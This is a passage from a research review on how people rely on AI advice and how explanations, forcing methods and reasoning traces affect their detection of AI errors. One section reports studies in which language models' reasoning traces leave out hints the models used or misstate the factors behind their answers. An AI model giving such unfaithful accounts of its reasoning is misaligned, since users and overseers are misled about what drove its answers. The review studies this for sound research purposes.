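A less intrusive method is to give people part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of this method. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

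### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can increase overreliance, even though it might be expected to make them think by giving them an independent answer to compare with the AI's. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people predicted whether students would drop out. The estimated odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high when people answered first as when they saw the advice immediately.

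Spillner and colleagues found this surprising because they had reason to expect that participants who cared little about the task would stick to their first answer. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's assessment of it.

Another possible reason is that the task had only two answers. A first answer is useful as a check only when the person and the AI make different mistakes. With two options, if a person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, they had to match, and the agreement may have made the person surer of the mistake. Such matches were probably rarer in the meal experiment, where people chose from about ten ingredients.

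The experiment was limited because nothing depended on the answers and only four cases could reveal overreliance. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing methods, so their result is not strong evidence for answering first in particular. Whether answering first helps probably depends on the task, so a designer would have to test it on the specific task.

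### Stepping in when trust is very high or very low

Forcing people to think about every output wastes time on the ones they would have judged well anyway. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to intervene only when a user's trust was likely to distort their judgement. Lay participants answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI and could revise their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

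Srinivasan and Thomason found that people's trust in the AI on one problem predicted their behaviour on the next well. When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three groups of participants, trust correlated strongly with how often people switched to the AI's answer (between 0.80 and 0.95). Spillner and colleagues found a much weaker link, but they compared individuals, while Srinivasan and Thomason compared averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people.

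When a user's trust fell below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, the AI gave a reason or two why the answer might be wrong. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance as the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates. Supporting explanations reduced it by 9 to 38% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt reduced it by 19 to 36% when trust was high. Both worked with doctors and lay people. Giving the explanations every time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

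Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses, though only with lay people. Making participants wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. Some of the benefit of the supporting explanations may also have come from a delay, since participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

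In a further test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, adapting the explanations to users' trust raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% when trust was high or low. The method therefore works with a real model, but it requires knowing how much the user trusts the system. The researchers tried to infer this from the interaction, and their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported. Outside an experiment, few people would rate their trust after every answer, and few would learn straight away whether the answer was right. The groups of doctors were also small, with 20 in each condition.

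High trust may also be well founded, in which case reasons for doubt could do more harm than good.

### What people say about checking

Experiments usually make checking part of the task, whereas in daily life people have to decide to do it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

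The reasons people gave for not checking match the terms of the rule quite well. Some use AI only for things that don't matter, so the loss from an error (L) is low. Others think the probability of an error (p) is low, either from their own experience or because the AI has access to the whole internet. Some checked at first and stopped as they came to trust it. One respondent objected to the effort of checking: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

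About 11% said they check when an output looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is an easy way to decide what to check, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Many errors in fluent AI text will be hard to spot. The survey also relies on self-reports, and people who know they ought to check may exaggerate how often they do.

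Respondents disliked being told that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred reminders to check the results, and some wanted to know how. Warnings that only mention the possibility of error do not seem to achieve much. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on false AI answers and found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a warning may make users slightly more doubtful of every output, but it does not help them decide which one to check. The review found better results for features that make checking easier, such as cited sources, and for descriptions of where a system tends to fail.

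One comparison of 18 studies, all of which examined reliance, distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding in verifying it, and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. The comparison classes only six of the studies as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. For most interventions, researchers know whether people accepted fewer wrong answers but not whether they checked more.

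*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users in which trusting a chatbot's answers and checking them were almost uncorrelated (0.01). About two-thirds agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, while only 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. The result challenges an assumption in much research on trust, that people who trust a system more will check it less. Pyae argues that for these users checking has become a routine that is compatible with trust.

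The argument is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly. It measured each attitude with a single question, and the participants were mostly students, three-quarters of them in computing or engineering. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation changed to −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. The data therefore rule out a strong tendency for trusting users to check less, but not a modest one.

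Even a true correlation of zero between trust and checking would fit the cost-benefit account, because trust affects only p. Someone who trusts a chatbot may still check a figure for a client because a mistake would be expensive. Among Pyae's participants, 68% said they always verify factual content and 52% numbers, but only 37% creative ideas. People who check a lot may also come to trust a chatbot because its answers keep turning out to be right.

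### Why people miss rare errors

Checking every output would deal with errors that do not look suspicious only if people stayed good at finding them, and research on visual search suggests that they do not. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

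*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in experts, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

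Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. After many images without a target, people may become less willing to report one (a criterion shift, in signal detection terms), even though they can still distinguish targets equally well. They may also get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives as the explanation for some cases. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

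Similar problems arise when people supervise machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

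In the rule, d falls as p falls. If Wolfe's figures applied to AI outputs, a check would catch 93% of errors when half the outputs were wrong but only 70% when one in 100 was. If a missed error led to a loss of 60 minutes, a check at the lower error rate would save an average of 0.42 minutes, so it would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 25 seconds. The more accurate tool would still be safer, because a user who checked 1,000 outputs from each tool would miss three of its ten errors, compared with 35 of the other tool's 500.

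Adding reviewers does not necessarily help when targets are rare, because they all become less likely to report one. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images, only 10% of which contained a target. Individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining several people's judgements of each image raised the miss rate, because the majority usually missed the target.

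The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and this also increased false alarms. Forced pauses may therefore help a user who would not otherwise have thought about an answer, but do less for one scanning for a rare mistake. Rewards are more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that they reduce the effect, which fits the idea that people look harder when more is at stake.

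In most of these experiments, people scan an image for something that is probably not there. Reading a long AI-written draft for mistakes is similar. But a tenant checking a notice period against the clause in the lease knows where to look and what to compare, so a mistake is probably harder to miss, even when mistakes are rare.

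## Explanations of how the system reached its answer

Many AI outputs can't be checked against a document, the way a tenant can check a notice period against the lease. People find out whether a fraud score or an estimated house price was right only later, if at all. Researchers have long hoped that people could spot errors in such outputs by seeing how the system reached its answer.

### Feature importance

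A feature is a single piece of information that a model uses, such as the age of a customer's account. A feature-importance explanation lists the features that weighed most in a particular output and shows which way each one pushed it. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, describe such a display for analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The system produces it in four steps:

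1. A model gives the payment a risk score, drawing on 111 features.
2. A second program, called an explainer, estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. An explainer named LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of the payment, runs them all through the model and fits a simple formula to the results.
3. The system sorts the features by the size of their effect and keeps the top six.
4. It puts these six into everyday language and colours them red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

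When the input is a text, designers usually highlight words instead, as in the hotel review experiments.

Suppose a payment gets a high risk score, and the main reason shown in red is that the delivery address differs from the billing address. The analyst sees from the customer's history that the customer sends a present to the same delivery address every December. That is an innocent reason for the difference, so the analyst approves the payment.

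This works only if the listed features really drove the score and the analyst knows something about them that the model doesn't. If the payment is fraudulent for a reason that no feature captures, the list will look sensible and the analyst will learn nothing from it.

It is also hard to know whether the listed features are the ones the model relied on. Jesus and colleagues ran three explainers on the same payments, and two of them, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, agreed on only about half of the features they listed. The third, LIME, used 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations, so the analysts saw much the same list from case to case.

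### Models that people can read

Designers can avoid explainers by using a model simple enough to read. A formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results is a completely faithful explanation of its own answers.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested such models in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some participants saw the formula's weights, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

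In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature black box. On average, people's adjustments made the estimates worse, so they would have done better to follow the model.

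The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the three bathrooms added $1.05 million and the prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights had all the information needed to notice this, yet they corrected the prediction less than participants with the black box did. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

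Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that seeing the model's weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and their later experiments support this explanation. When participants estimated all the prices before they first saw the model, those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out an apartment's unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

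The test of error detection used very few apartments, and all the participants were lay people. But they missed a large error even though they saw exactly how the model worked, so the result cannot be blamed on unfaithful explanations, a common excuse for disappointing results.

### When people and AI are equally accurate

Explanations often seemed to help in early experiments because the AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made people follow its advice more often also raised their accuracy. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

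Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their study had 1,626 participants and three tasks. In one task people judged whether beer reviews were positive, and in another they did the same for book reviews. The AI was right 84% of the time on each. In the third, people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, which the AI got right 65% of the time and people 67%.

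One group in each task worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, no program could produce decent explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them, including a supporting argument for each wrong option. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right and could earn a bonus for beating the AI.

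People and AI together did better than either alone in all three tasks, but the explanations did not contribute to the improvement. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw highlights. The difference was not significant on any of the three tasks.

Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but, on beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Averages hide these opposite effects. With explanations, people became more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

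On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% in the cases where the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw it fail on obvious cases and learned to rely on it less. Participants who judged book reviews were also the most likely to report ignoring the AI, which is consistent with this.

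Bansal and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by having the system give a case for its second most likely answer as well as its first when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended. But knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which answer is right, and people were no more accurate overall.

Replacing the computer's highlights with better ones that a researcher had picked by hand did not lead to more correct answers either, although participants liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

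### Fraud analysts and data scientists

People who do a task for a living might make better use of explanations than online participants do. Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts and real payments for which the retailer's model had given uncertain predictions.

In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts were right on 62% of payments when they saw only the payment data, and on 51% when they also saw the model's risk score. When they saw explanations as well, they were right on 57 to 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

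Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, made the task more like the analysts' job. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real data, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue the retailer would have lost to wrong decisions, with a missed fraud costing more than a blocked customer. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment time. The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

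| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per payment | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
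| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The score saved the analysts almost half a minute per payment. Adding explanations made them 6 to 16 seconds slower per payment than with the score alone and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They reported being sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27 to 36% with a real explanation. But they passed on doubtful cases about as often either way.

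The choice of measure matters because an analyst who approved every payment would have made the right decision about 85% of the time, which is better than any figure in the table, but would have let every fraud through.

The study had only three analysts, so the result may not hold for others. The sham explanations also came last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations of any kind. Still, the study used real experts and real data, and it measured what the retailer cares about.

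Data scientists use the same explainers to look for faults in the models they build. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how well this works with two tools, the SHAP explainer and a package for building readable models. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others try to find such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more. According to Jude's summary of the study (2020), the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Training in statistics therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will read an explanation correctly or find a fault it might reveal.

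Other kinds of help may work better than explanations of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which people matched documents, a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Highlights from standard explainers led to worse decisions than the model's score alone, although most participants thought the highlights helped. Another method highlighted similar passages in the two documents, and people who saw these made better decisions than with the score alone. These highlights gave people evidence about the match itself, which they could judge, rather than an explanation of the model.

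### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to the second result.

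When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

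Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has named the wrong one, but it is a guess because the pooled results don't show how people decided.

Combinations fell short by 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results.

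In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same studies and offered a more hopeful reading. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out which answers were right, so in most of the experiments people had no chance to learn when the AI or its explanations deserved trust.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and AI performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48, which includes no gain. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

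The evidence for this is correlational, as they acknowledge. None of the studies gave feedback to only some participants, and those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The comparison also can't show what the explanations contributed. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who had both explanations and feedback did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did those who had feedback without explanations.

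### Reasoning traces

The experiments so far used formulas, decision-tree models and small text classifiers, mostly from before 2023. Many of today's assistants offer a different kind of explanation by showing users some version of a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. Developers introduced traces because they make answers more accurate. But traces are in ordinary language and look like arguments, so users might hope to find the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

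Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

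| Reasoning trace | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who noticed a flaw trusted the system much less (1.99 on average) than those who missed it (3.12). Those who missed it trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound trace. So people respond sensibly to errors they see, but they overlook many of them, especially missing steps, probably because it is harder to notice what isn't there. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered traces from six AI models.

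A second model could check the trace instead, but missing steps were also the errors the six models caught least often, at rates of 30 to 68%. Prompting a model to look specifically for omissions raised the rate to 90%, but the model then also reported errors in half of the sound traces.

Cautious wording also led people to report errors more often, in 50% of traces with phrases such as "perhaps" compared with 41% of traces with confident phrases such as "without doubt". These averages seem to include sound traces, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling flawed traces from sound ones.

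The experiment probably overstates how much people notice in everyday use, because the question about errors prompted them to look. But moral verdicts are unusually hard to check, and some participants may have thought the missing steps were too obvious to state.

Even a reader who finds no flaw in a trace may know something that the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied this with 752 participants who played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, both the participant and the AI saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other two. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

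In each round, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others watched a short or a long version of its reasoning appear word by word.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
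| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Participants in every group used what they knew and became more accurate. But those who saw the reasoning deferred to the AI more often, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. They also gained less from knowing that fact themselves. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

"Crowding out" may be slightly too strong a term. The researchers measured the gain as the difference between the two halves of the experiment, and showing the reasoning had already made people a little more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. The smaller gain may therefore partly reflect a better start. The rise in agreement in the second half, about four percentage points, is more direct evidence. That is modest for a single decision but would add up over thousands of job applications.

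The form of a reasoning trace may matter more than its length. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning. They took arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the traces. Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, tried to find the errors.

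| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common of several lines of reasoning | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

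Plain steps worked best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred to see a plan first. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, participants most often chose the series of smaller problems, even though that format produced the most false alarms. Like the fraud analysts, they were poor judges of what helped them.

The ranking is tentative because each figure rests on few judgements. The 95.5% for plain steps, for example, is consistent with people finding 21 of 22 errors. The researchers also planted errors in the general-knowledge problems in only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the formats were not all tested on the same kinds of error. The study measured whether people could find a mistake in a trace when asked to look for one, which is different from whether they would reject a wrong answer.

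### Whether traces are faithful

If a trace contains a valid argument for the answer, a user can follow the argument without needing to know whether the model reached the answer that way. Faithfulness matters when the user treats the trace as evidence of what influenced the answer. For example, an assistant might confirm a notice period of 60 days only because the tenant's question suggested that figure. If the trace mentions only the lease, the tenant will mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

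A model's reasoning trace can misrepresent the factors that determined its answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 (cited by Lim and colleagues). Park and colleagues cite two later papers. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly models' written explanations supported their answers and found that many did not support them well. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that models often used hints slipped into questions without mentioning them in the trace.

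All three papers tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the rates they report may be out of date. They still show that a trace can be coherent without being faithful. Users also rarely see the whole trace. Chen and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Gemini display shortened versions, so an important step may be missing even if the model wrote it down.

Most participants in Park and colleagues' study overlooked gaps in the traces' arguments. Making traces more faithful would not solve this problem, because a faithful trace can still contain a flawed argument.

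### Debugging, audit and learning

Most of these experiments tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an individual output. Defenders can reply that explanations also have other purposes. Bansal and colleagues list several, such as helping developers find faults in a model, teaching people a task and meeting legal duties. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that a regulator who asks why someone was refused a loan needs something different from a manager who uses the same model to make decisions.

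The case for explanations is strongest in debugging, because a developer who learns from a single explanation that a model relies on something absurd can correct the model for every future case. A fraud analyst, by contrast, has to judge each payment, and explanations that help with one payment in 100 may not be worth the time it takes to read them all. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier research in which people who understood a model better were also better at debugging it.

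The sham explanations in the fraud experiment partly support this. When the display listed irrelevant features such as the seconds on the clock, the analysts rated the quality of their information much lower, so they had noticed something was wrong. Their decisions were no worse, because the payment data and the score were as good as before. The odd list distracted the analysts, but a developer would have had good reason to investigate it.

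Explanations seem less helpful for finding subtler faults. Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists debugging models and found that they trusted the tools too much. Chen and Talwalkar cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues on models that rely on a misleading pattern in their training data. According to its title, explanations "may be ineffective" for finding such patterns when nobody knows of them beforehand. Explanations therefore seem more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for discovering a new one.

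There is less evidence on whether people learn from explanations. Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues learned to predict the output of a simple formula, and the analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations work better when people get feedback. But no experiment described here tested whether people who had studied an AI's explanations did the task better afterwards without the AI.

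None of the experiments tested audits or appeals. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. If an applicant learns that a bank refused a loan because of a debt they have already repaid, they can contest the refusal. Faithfulness matters more here than in most of the experiments, since an applicant given a plausible but false reason will contest the wrong thing.

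## Explanations that let the user check the answer

Feature lists and reasoning traces describe how an AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision about whether to accept that answer only as far as it helps the person verify it. Their test of improvement is complementary performance, which means the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

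### Hard to find, easy to check

The idea has a parallel in computer science, where some problems are very hard to solve but a proposed solution is easy to check. Suppose a host wants to seat 60 wedding guests at three large tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled sit together. The number of possible plans is roughly 4 followed by 28 zeros, and no known method quickly finds one that works for every guest list. But a host who is given a plan can check it by going through the list of quarrels and making sure each pair is at different tables. Computer scientists call a plan that passes this check a certificate. The seating problem belongs to a large family of NP-complete problems, all of which have certificates that a computer can check quickly.

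Fok and Weld put the highlighted mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues in the same category. Mazes are not NP-complete, since a computer can solve them quickly. But a person can check a path through a large maze much faster than they could find one, without knowing how the AI found it.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments, each for one task, and recorded whether the explanation let the person check the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

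| Did the explanation enable verification? | Complementary performance | No complementary performance | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The successes came from tasks such as solving mazes and answering factual questions.

### Why most explanations don't allow a check

An explanation that highlights supporting text lets a person verify some answers but not others. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers Ulm, Germany, and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, so the person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In the other example, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights passages that support this. The reviewer praises the special effects but then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review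 to discover this, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

The AI's verdict on the review is plausible but wrong, and Fok and Weld think explanations rarely expose an error more clearly than this one does. Some do, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a spot outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis may be correct, and rejecting it because of the misplaced highlight could be a mistake, so the doctor still has to read the scan from scratch.

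Many checks also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but a path through a wall does not prove that it is unreachable, because there may be another route. Similarly, a bad seating plan does not prove that the guests are impossible to seat.

Even a partial check can be useful. Fok and Weld expect that a line showing 90% of the route to a maze's exit would save enough effort to help. Outcomes that depend partly on chance are the hardest to verify on their scale. An offender's age may be correlated with the risk of reoffending, but a judge can't look up whether a particular offender will reoffend.

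A small change to a question can make a good explanation useless. If the task is to say which of three exits has the shortest route, a line to the recommended exit shows that a route exists but not that the other two are longer. Fok and Weld predict that this line would not produce complementary performance, but that lines showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. The prediction is reasonable, though a person who compared the three lines at a glance would still have to trust the AI that no exit has a shorter route than the one shown, so the lines would not prove the answer.

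### Demonstrability in groups

Psychologists met the same problem in groups of people. When one member of a group has the right answer, the others do not always adopt it. In 1980 Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the term demonstrability for what makes the difference. As Fok and Weld summarise it, an answer is demonstrable under four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics for dealing with the problem.
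2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

A simple algebra problem meets all four conditions for demonstrability, and Laughlin and Ellis showed in 1986 that a group needs only one member with the right answer to solve such problems. A jury awarding an art prize is at the opposite extreme because its members have to agree on what counts as good before they can choose. Laughlin also noted that a group testing hypotheses can demonstrate that one of them conflicts with the evidence, but not which of the remaining ones is true.

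The third condition matters most for AI tools, because it makes verifiability depend on the user as well as the explanation. A line of algebra, for example, helps users check an answer only if they know algebra.

The fourth condition can fail in human groups for social reasons. Nate Meikle, who studies problem solving in teams, says in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that people may want to please their boss more than to get the right answer. A language model can produce arguments for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the user can tell the two apart. Users also have less chance to find out than group members do, because most explanations that researchers have tested were single fixed displays that people could not question.

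### How the studies were coded

The pattern in Fok and Weld's table is unlikely to be luck. Even if all three ambiguous results count as successes, a random shuffle would put all five verifiable explanations among the successes only about once in 2,000 tries. The weak point is that Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves and describe no procedure for judging verifiability without knowing each experiment's result.

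Some of the classifications are debatable. Parrish et al. and Bowman et al. gave people similar tasks, but the table counts the explanations as unverifiable in Parrish et al.'s experiment, which failed, and as verifiable in Bowman et al.'s, which succeeded. There may be a good reason to classify them differently, but a coder who knows the results will find such a reason more easily.

At least two of the five successes are also less clear than the table suggests. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), more than 500 people read or heard an AI's answers to factual questions and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers picked questions the AI got right exactly half the time, so anyone who accepted more right answers than wrong ones outperformed it. But nobody answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment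 cannot show that people did better with it than they would have alone. The researchers also removed questions where the AI was right but its explanation failed to support the answer, and users might have rejected correct answers in those cases. Hearing a supporting sentence from Wikipedia helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than hearing the AI's confidence did, but it also often misled them into accepting wrong answers.

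In *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), people played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question is revealed word by word and players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A computer teammate showed its best guesses with scores, passages that matched the question, and highlighted keywords. Experts knew enough to overrule the computer when it was wrong. Novices played more aggressively with its help but were worse at telling useful help from misleading help. Laughlin's third condition would predict this difference between experts and novices, which a single "yes" in the verification column does not show.

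### Later experiments

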